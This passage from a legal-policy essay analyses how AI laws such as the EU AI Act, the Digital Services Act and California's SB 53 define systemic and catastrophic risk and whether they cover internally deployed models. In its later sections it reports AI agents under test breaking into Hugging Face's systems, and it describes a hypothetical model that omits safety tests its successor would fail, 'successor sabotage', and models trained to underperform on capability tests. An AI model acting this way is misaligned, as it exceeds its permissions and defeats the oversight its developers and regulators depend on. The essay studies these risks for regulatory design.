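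The calculation depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of an accident. If the developer's experts put it at 1 in a million, the expected cost falls to 500,000 euros a year, and the same safeguard looks far too expensive. Honest experts could disagree by that much because there are few past accidents to learn from.

When the odds are this uncertain, courts often ask what other companies do. This works badly in a new industry if every company is careless. In an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI statute should state this rule, so that developers cannot defend skipping a test on the grounds that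 their competitors skipped it too.

Developers may also argue that they did not know about the danger. Woods and Perrin write that, under existing case law, an employer does not break its duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger. This is another reason for an AI statute to specify what developers must find out, through a minimum set of tests that the regulator can update.

Woods and Perrin suggest making the duty more concrete by borrowing a method from pollution control. The regulator and the company agree on a test for the harm, the company measures the harm and spends money to reduce it, and they repeat the test to see whether the spending worked. This method suits frequent, measurable failures, such as wrong drug doses. It works less well for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, though a regulator could still measure how easily testers get around a model's safeguards.

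Critics can reasonably object that a company should know what the law requires before it is punished. A code of practice helps meet that objection. In a case described by 2 Hare Court (2019), a set of London barristers' chambers, the company Faltec admitted offences involving legionella, the bacteria found at the Science Museum. An official code already warned about "dead legs", sections of pipe where water stands still, so Faltec could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. AI developers have far less settled guidance of this kind.

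Codes can also change faster than statutes, which is the main advantage of a broad duty. In September 2026 Ofcom amended its codes to say that certain higher-risk services should check uploads against databases of known intimate images. A month later it added a requirement for some services to prepare for sudden threats to public safety. Neither change needed a new Act. A government review of the British health and safety system, which Woods and Perrin cite, found no case for radical change and strong support among respondents for the "reasonably practicable" standard. The respondents were mostly judging familiar workplace dangers, so this is only modest evidence that the standard would work for AI.

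The other common worry is hindsight. After a disaster, the warning signs look obvious, and a judge may forget how many other warnings turned out to be false. A duty based on risk should reduce this problem, because an inspector can act while the outcome is still unknown. But inspectors often learn of a danger through an accident, so some of the problem remains. The prosecution in *Chargot*, for example, followed a death.

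Both worries are smaller if the regulator can issue a notice before it punishes anyone. HSE can serve an improvement notice, which requires an employer to fix a problem, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity. An AI regulator could order a developer to run a named test within 30 days and fine it for refusing. The developer would know exactly what to do, and nobody would be judging its conduct in hindsight after a disaster. The regulator could then keep prosecution without a notice for serious cases, such as a developer that hides a dangerous test result.

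## Writing a systemic-risk duty

A systemic-risk duty, unlike a general duty of care, names the dangers to society that a company must look for and reduce. A company has no legal reason to look for a danger that the statute's definition leaves out.

### The idea from banking

Suppose ten banks each have 5 million euros of capital to absorb losses, and each own 40 million euros' worth of the same bond. If one bank gets into trouble and sells its bonds, the price falls by 5 percent and the others lose 2 million each, which they can absorb. If three banks sell at once, the price falls by 15 percent, and the other seven lose 6 million each and fail. An inspector who checked any one bank's books would conclude that it could survive another bank's collapse, and would see the danger only by examining all ten together.

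Until the crash, every customer can still withdraw their money, so nobody has grounds to complain. A supervisor therefore needs the power to make the banks hold more capital, or fewer of those bonds, while everything still seems fine.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea of systemic risk to the 1930s, when runs on local banks set off failures across the financial system. The idea entered policy with a 1990 report by central bankers, and the EU wrote it into law after the 2008 crisis. A widely cited definition of systemic risk is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts".

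AI could fail in a similar way. If hospitals buy diagnostic tools from different companies that all used similar training data, each tool might pass its own tests, yet an unusual new disease could mislead all of them at once. Hacker and colleagues want regulators to look for such connections. The EU's digital laws borrow the term "systemic risk" from banking, but they mostly address risks from one company or one model at a time and use "systemic" to mean something closer to "dangerous on a large scale".

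### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to cover four areas:

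- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) apply that standard to elections. A platform must deal with "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on an election, so the Commission does not have to identify a deceived voter. The AI Act's ban on manipulation, by contrast, requires significant harm to a person or group.

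The DSA never defines "systemic". Hacker and colleagues cite critics who worry that an open list leaves the meaning to political pressure and to negotiation between platforms and regulators. The law also does not reach beyond platforms, so it does not apply when a ministry or a bank uses an AI model for its own decisions, however many people those decisions affect. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that where a company has built AI into a very large platform, regulators start from the DSA's risk assessment.

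### The AI Act's definition and duties

The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65), which the European Union's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
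- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole".
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover harms with no identifiable victim, but the rest of the definition narrows its scope considerably.

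To decide which models to regulate, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Hacker and colleagues argue that capability alone should not be enough to regulate a model, since a very advanced model with nearly perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk.

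Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, to protect them and their physical infrastructure against attack, and to report serious incidents. Their broadest duty is to "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" will matter for models that stay inside the company. Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk, whereas the DSA's "reasonable, proportionate and effective" gives a regulator a standard to apply, though a vague one.

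### The Code of Practice's four risks

A voluntary code fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Commission published in July 2025 as part of its code for general-purpose models. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with Article 55, or they can demonstrate another adequate method. Everyone who signs must assess four specified risks:

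- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each of these, the developer has to define measurable levels of capability, test which level its model has reached and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can break into a well-defended company network without expert help, and its new model almost does this in tests. The code requires a safety margin because the tests may have underestimated the model, or better tools may make it more capable. The developer might have to treat the model as already dangerous, limit access to vetted customers, and assess it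 again before going further.

Developers must also search for other systemic risks, considering the code's examples, such as discrimination, damage to democratic processes and "concentration of power". These count as systemic risks only if the developer concludes that they meet the AI Act's definition, but it must analyse the four specified risks regardless.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

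- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold as SB 53 and that Illinois defines catastrophic risk similarly. Only a handful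 of models exceeded that threshold in July 2026.

The single-incident rule could exclude very large losses. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The losses total $2 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold, so the law covers them only if a court treats them all as one incident.

Some rule of this kind makes sense because a model with a billion users will probably contribute to 51 deaths eventually, as most widely used products do, and a law about catastrophes should not treat those deaths together as a catastrophe. A drafter could write "a single incident or a series of related incidents", which would cover the thefts without adding up unrelated accidents. That change would still do little to address harms that involve no deaths or property damage.

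### Four harms under each wording

The differences are easier to see with specific cases:

- **A large cyberattack.** A criminal gang uses an advanced model to shut down payment systems, destroying $3 billion worth of property. A gang member directs each step.
- **Mass discrimination.** Thousands of employers use hiring tools built on one model, which ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower.
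- **Slow erosion of oversight.** Benefits officials gradually stop checking a model's recommendations, although they can still reject them or switch it off.
- **Concentration of power.** An AI company keeps its best model for itself and uses it to dominate several industries and outmanoeuvre the officials who regulate them.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act definition | Code's four specified risks | SB 53 |
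|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | Only if it runs through a very large platform | Yes, if advanced models make such attacks much easier | Yes | Probably not, because a person directs it |
| Mass discrimination | Yes on a very large platform, but not in an employer's own software | Arguable | No, but developers must consider it | No |
| Slow erosion of oversight | No, because the benefits office is not a platform | Arguable, but hard to trace to one model's capabilities | No, but developers must consider damage to democratic processes | No |
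| Concentration of power | Only its effects on elections, public debate or security through a platform | Arguable, but the danger may not spread through the value chain | No, but developers must consider it | No |

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack by a gang that carefully supervises its model would fall outside the definition. This is surprising, because the legislature's own findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a danger. A prosecutor might argue that someone who only picks the targets is not providing meaningful oversight, but dropping the condition for cyberattacks would be simpler. The Code has no such condition and covers any model that makes large attacks much easier for criminals.

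Concentration of power fits the AI Act badly for a different reason. Article 3(65) covers dangers that spread from a model to the businesses and products that use it. When a company refuses to share its model, the danger comes instead from that company having an ability that nobody else has. A drafter who wants to cover this case should require the developer to assess what it could do with the model itself.

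The benefits office example shows a limit of the Code's loss-of-control category. The officials can still shut the model down, but they no longer use their judgement. The developer might not know this, since the change happens in an office it has never visited, so part of the duty would have to fall on the office.

### Whether only advanced models create systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues think it is a "conceptual error" to limit systemic risk, as the AI Act does, to dangers specific to the most advanced models. In banking, systemic risk comes from how institutions interact, and even a small bank can start a panic. Similarly, a fairly simple AI system could do widespread damage if thousands of organisations depended on it. People already use older image models to make fake nude pictures of real people on a large scale.

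How much the definition covers depends on what "specific" means. If it meant that only advanced models could pose the risk, the definition would cover almost nothing, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and spread disinformation. It would cover most harms if the risk only had to come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this wider reading but conclude that the Act and the Commission's guidelines support one in between, which requires that advanced models make the risk significantly greater.

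On this middle reading, a developer could argue that false information from a new model is not a systemic risk under the Act, because newer models tend to invent facts less often than older ones. But if many more people use and trust the new model, it could still mislead more people in total. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to including false information as a systemic risk.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias, but one study they cite found that subtler bias increased with model size. They still conclude that mass discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, mainly because businesses use advanced models widely. They also argue that it affects the EU market, for example by keeping suitable people out of jobs. But they would delete the market condition, since harm to democracy or human dignity can be serious without much economic effect.

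The best defence of the Act is practical, since testing a model thoroughly is expensive and a regulator with few experts can't start with every model. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also expected hundreds of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. Other laws can deal with dangers from simpler models. For instance, the 2026 amendment bans AI systems designed to make intimate pictures of people without their consent, whatever the size of the model.

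Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models for practical reasons, but they want the law to define systemic risk separately from the models it regulates. At present, a developer whose model is clearly covered can decline to assess a danger because older models pose it too. With separate definitions, the developer would have to assess every systemic risk from that model. The California Legislature was more candid about its choice, acknowledging in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

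### Whether the Code neglects fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues also object that the Code sidelines fundamental rights. Its list of specified risks mentions them only in connection with manipulation, although Article 3(65) lists them alongside health and safety. During the drafting, people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers disagreed strongly with those who wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination, which vulnerable people may already be suffering.

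Hacker and colleagues concede that the Code can still cover discrimination, since developers must consider risks to fundamental rights during their wider search, and the Code lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk. They doubt that developers will take these indirect provisions seriously. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a developer that wants to save money can decide that discrimination does not meet the definition of systemic risk.

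For harms without an identifiable victim, though, the bigger gap is the treatment of shared institutions. A rejected job applicant may have a claim under discrimination or data protection law, but a public that has gradually lost control over its benefits system has no equivalent claim. Adding "serious damage to democratic institutions" to the specified risks would therefore help more than adding discrimination, though someone would still have to work out how to test for such damage.

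### Whether EU law is really about rights

Mei and Sag (2025) make a more sweeping criticism in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They argue that EU technology law uses fundamental rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They say this reflects Europe's long history of balancing the interests of rival states. They compare the EU and the United States in five fields, including data privacy, labour and misinformation, and conclude that other countries should not copy the EU's rules on the assumption that they are morally superior.

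This argument is mainly against the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) describes EU regulation as human-centred and driven by rights. Both sides can quote Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which first lists improving the internal market and then promises a high level of protection for fundamental rights, "including democracy".

The DSA partly supports Mei and Sag. Article 34 requires platforms to assess their effects on a long list of rights, but the article itself gives users no claim. The GDPR fits their theory much less well. The Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract used it to win an explanation from the company that had scored her, which is hard to dismiss as rhetoric.

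"Cover" also suggests a motive that the text of a law cannot prove. A legislature can sincerely want to protect rights and decide that managing risks is the best way to do so, just as food inspectors protect diners who could never sue over a dirty kitchen. Still, the argument is a useful reminder that a statute can refer to "fundamental rights" without giving anyone a right they can enforce. For harms without a victim, this may not be a disadvantage, because a law designed to keep institutions stable can be enforced without a claimant.

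### How much companies decide for themselves

Under all of these laws, the company assesses its own risks first. That makes sense because it knows its product best, but it also has an interest in finding the product safe.

The DSA has the longest record. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, two European organisations that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, examined the platforms' second set of published reports, from November 2025, and found no substantive progress in how platforms understood and dealt with risks to elections and public debate. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and called the results sobering.

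Official reviewers have not been much tougher. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the first official overview relied on data from the platforms and concluded that they generally managed these risks effectively. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the overview for declining to assess whether platforms obeyed the law and for failing to identify good practices that others could copy.

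*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* is more hopeful and describes the DSA's process as a "virtuous loop", while acknowledging that such assessments are unfamiliar to both companies and regulators. A recent case against Meta gives this view some support. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Those reports helped the Commission show that Meta had known about the problem for years, although they did not stop the scams.

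AI developers have even more freedom over the central question of how much danger to accept. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own thresholds and follow them, but sets no minimum. A developer could announce that it will add safeguards once a model can shut down a national power grid unaided, then release a model that falls just short. The Code is stricter because the developer must justify its limits to the Commission's AI Office. It also requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access to most released models.

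A drafter can let companies design their own tests and still have the regulator set a minimum, for example by naming abilities that always require extra safeguards. Outside audits would also help, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, but someone else has to decide whether those promises were adequate.

### Enforcement by late 2026

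The Commission has used the DSA against several large companies. In July 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress 550 million euros, its largest DSA fine up to then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It has also issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok this year. TikTok called the first set, on addictive design, "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The latest, in November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which the app keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

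The preliminary findings against Meta followed on 3 December. They illustrate the banking approach, since the Commission could base its case on a poor assessment and weak safeguards without needing a defrauded customer to bring a claim. But all of these cases involve harm to users or shoppers, so they are only indirect evidence that the same duties can protect an election or a public institution.

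Enforcement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), although lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them.

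The office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A team of 36 will probably have to accept most of what developers report about their models and investigate only a few cases in depth.

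## Covering AI systems that never leave the laboratory

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Under most AI laws, releasing a product triggers the main duties, so lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules covered the unreleased model.

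A model answering test questions on an isolated computer is still in development. If an engineer uses the same model to fix the company's software, the company has deployed it internally. Internal deployment may last for weeks or permanently. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company might never release a model that gives it an advantage over its competitors.

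### Why the risks differ

In some ways internal use is safer than release. The users are employees whom the company knows, the company can switch the system off without cutting off customers, and a stranger who wants help with a weapon cannot reach the model.

For the same reason, companies tend to give internal systems fewer safeguards and much wider access. Kwon and Casper describe employees who can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems, so one careless or dishonest person could cause harm with it. A model more advanced than anything on sale is also worth stealing. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns that the industry's security is probably too weak to keep out attackers as capable as a foreign government.

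An unusual risk arises when a company uses one model to build the next. Suppose an internal model writes the safety tests for its successor and tends to leave out tests that its own work would fail. The successor passes, the company releases it, and a flaw that the missing tests would have caught reaches millions of users. IAPS also considers a worse version, "successor sabotage", in which a model corrupts the development of later ones. A regulator who examined only the released product would see the result of decisions that nobody outside the company had checked.

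### How much work companies give their own models

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90 percent of the company's code, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since someone still has to decide what to try, so Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of next step matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

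Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster. But it did not believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a summary of the company's August risk report.

OpenAI has set target dates for automating the same kind of work. Kwon and Casper quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

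Anthropic's figures are self-reported and OpenAI's dates are only goals, but they leave little doubt that internal deployment is already extensive. The models used internally are also newer than the ones outsiders can examine. According to Pistillo, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

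### The case for coverage under the AI Act

The AI Act does not state plainly whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo works through the question clause by clause. To illustrate the argument, suppose the developer that skipped Ruth's safety test has built its unreleased model into a coding agent, which its engineers in Dublin use every day.

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI *system* into service in the EU. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so giving the agent to the Dublin engineers appears to qualify.
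2. That achieves little by itself, because the Act's main duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, and coding is not one of them. The duty to assess systemic risk applies to general-purpose *models*, and Article 2 mentions only placing models "on the market".
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, connects the two. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
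4. The model inside the coding agent therefore counts as being on the market, and Article 55 obliges the developer to assess and reduce its systemic risks if it is one of the most advanced.

Pistillo adds that a model needs tools, permissions and connections to other software before it can do much useful work, so nearly every internally deployed model is part of a system. Excluding these models would also have the odd result that the Act would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable general ones.

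A shorter argument relies on the definition of "placing on the market", which includes supplying a model for use "in the course of a commercial activity". A company's use of a model in its own business might fit those words. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because "placing on the market" would then mean almost the same as "putting into service", and the Act would hardly need both terms.

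### Weak points in the argument

The four-step argument depends on a recital, and the EU's courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. A developer could reply that Article 2 does not extend "putting into service" to models, and that a recital cannot do so.

Under an exception in Recital 97, however, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes from this passage that the Act generally does not apply to models used only internally.

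Much then depends on the word "essential". If Claude writes nine-tenths of Anthropic's code, that work is hard to call inessential to the company's products, although Anthropic could argue that human engineers would otherwise have written the code. A laboratory that sells nothing has a much easier defence, since no product depends on its model. A regulator might answer that a dangerous model affects everyone's right to life. But a court would have to decide whether a small risk shared by everybody affects anyone's rights, and Ruth lost her case on much the same question.

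A developer could also keep the model away from its European staff. The Act covers some systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, for instance if the Dublin office used research that an internal system produced in California. If the system and its output both stayed in California, the Act would probably not apply, although an accident there could still do damage in Europe.

### The research exemptions

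AI companies can describe much of their internal work as research, so the EU AI Act's research exemptions are especially important here. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that the legal department also uses to draft contracts would not qualify. Recital 25 distinguishes purely scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the system is put into service.

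The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. By analogy, the Act would exempt a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception in the laboratory, but not a system that makes better use of a company's chips, because that improves the company's products.

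Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on a large scale, and EU data protection law counts some privately funded technological development as scientific research. A company might therefore build a model that does only AI research and claim the exemption, even if it expected the results to improve its next product.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes into service. This doesn't rule out covering internal deployment, since the exemption ends when the company starts using the system. But the law may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began with a test. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural flaw in a law written for finished models.

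Article 55 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to assess risks from a model's development. The Code of Practice extends this to the model's whole life, so a developer that intends to release a model should also assess risks from the months of internal use before release. But if the developer only ever tests the model, the duty to assess risks may never apply.

### Guidance and enforcement since then

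Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. Weil reads the same guidelines as keeping both of Recital 97's conditions. Weil's reading seems more likely to be correct, since guidelines can explain an Act but not extend it. Slaughter and May (2026) found that many of the issues that matter most to providers were still unclear in September 2026.

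The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model involved. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but that the Act may miss future ones. Andrš warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

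The argument for covering a model seems stronger than the argument against when a company uses it for daily work, but much weaker when the company is only testing it. Drafters elsewhere should not copy wording that leaves this important question to a preamble.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer therefore does not have to publish the law's pre-deployment report for a model that it keeps to itself. Separate clauses deal with internal use by large developers:

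- Their published safety plans must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- They must review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company.
- They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law from Cal OES, the state emergency office, links to a confidential portal for these summaries. Developers must submit them every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they have chosen "another reasonable schedule".

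These clauses settle the question that the AI Act leaves open, but the statute does not define "extensively". One developer might review its assessments once fifty engineers are using a model, while another might wait until the whole company depends on it. The state also receives the developer's conclusions without the test data behind them. The internal-use duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing could escape them, however powerful its model.

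New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its clauses on internal use are almost identical to California's. The act also requires large developers to register with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, but it does not apply to models with no connection to the state.

Illinois used the same template for its 2026 law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* compares with the other two. The law also takes effect in January 2027, although developers do not need a safety plan until 2028. All three states define catastrophic risk to include danger from a model's development, storage and use, so the theft of an unreleased model could count if it might lead to one of the listed disasters. But Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties begin at deployment, which leaves Illinois with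 only indirect control over training.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that kept its system to itself.

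A bipartisan draft bill in the House could weaken the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording seems especially likely to cover the clauses on internal use, because companies use their unreleased models largely to develop new ones.

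### Gaps that better definitions would not close

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the EU, California, New York and Senate texts. One is unclear scope, as with the word "extensively" and Recital 97. The other two would remain even if every definition were perfect.

Internal systems change more often than the laws require anyone to assess them. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January. During February it trains the model further on the company's own code every day, connects it to new tools and makes five specialised copies. By March the January assessment no longer describes the system, but no single change was large enough for the developer to call it material. Developers have less reason to avoid such constant change in an internal model than in a released one, because no customers depend on it staying stable.

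The EU's Code of Practice handles this somewhat better than a fixed timetable, because it requires developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to more tools, but the developer decides whether a change is material. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. That would help with new models, but not with a long series of small changes to an old one.

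Regulators also cannot see which internal systems exist. A power to demand documents is useful only if the regulator knows which company to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to show that a law covers a company, but can demand that information only from companies the law covers. New York's register will identify the large developers, but not the systems they run internally. In the EU, the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market, so for other models the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

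Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators station inspectors inside power plants, with live access to monitoring data. Stix and colleagues found that the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides commonly limit who may handle the material inside the organisation, long before anyone sells a product. Those regulators usually know what substance they are regulating, whereas an AI regulator may first have to discover what a model can do.

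### Choosing a trigger

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards have to address risky private uses as well as public releases. To do this, a law needs some event other than release to trigger the developer's duties. Each of the obvious candidates has a loophole and would also cover some harmless activity.

| Trigger | Example | How a developer could evade it | Where it would overreach |
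|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training takes more than 10^26 operations | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | A huge model that only translates documents |
| Capability | The model can do a week of AI research unaided | Test it half-heartedly, or train it to do badly on the test | A capable model that is still in an isolated test environment |
| Access granted | The model may change working software or start training runs | Divide the permissions among several agents | Ordinary coding tools at thousands of companies |
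| Share of research done by AI | AI leads more than half of the company's research | Count every project that a human signs off as human-led | A university group that uses AI heavily but builds nothing dangerous |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check, and SB 53 closes one loophole by counting the computing a developer later uses to retrain a model. Kwon and Casper also suggest requiring a company to comply once the total computing it uses to run a model passes a limit. Such limits are hard to manipulate, but they don't track danger very closely.

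The share of research done by AI would make a poor trigger for regulation because it depends on what the regulator counts, even though it seems the most direct measure of the risk that worries people most. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude writes more than 90 percent of the company's code, but research is moving less than twice as fast. A law that applied once AI did "half the research" would cover Anthropic if the regulator counted code, but not if it counted the extra research that AI had made possible, which is still less than half of the total. Regulators should still collect the figures, because a sudden rise would be a good reason to visit the laboratory.

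Access is probably the best basis for a duty to assess, since it determines how much damage a system could do, and a company's own computers record who or what has permission to change them. Kwon and Casper suggest something similar, with duties that depend on whether the company relies on the system's work, gives it sensitive access or runs it with reduced safeguards. A drafter could combine access with a computing threshold to leave out ordinary coding tools:

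> The developer of a frontier model must assess the risks to the public and send the assessment to the regulator before the model does work the developer relies on, or gains access to any software, training run or security control outside an isolated test environment.

The developer would have to repeat the assessment at least every three months, and before giving the model a new kind of access. Small changes could then build up for no more than three months before someone had to review them together.

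This clause exempts genuine testing only while the system remains isolated. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the proposed clause, OpenAI would have had to halt the test or assess the danger in late May, more than a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

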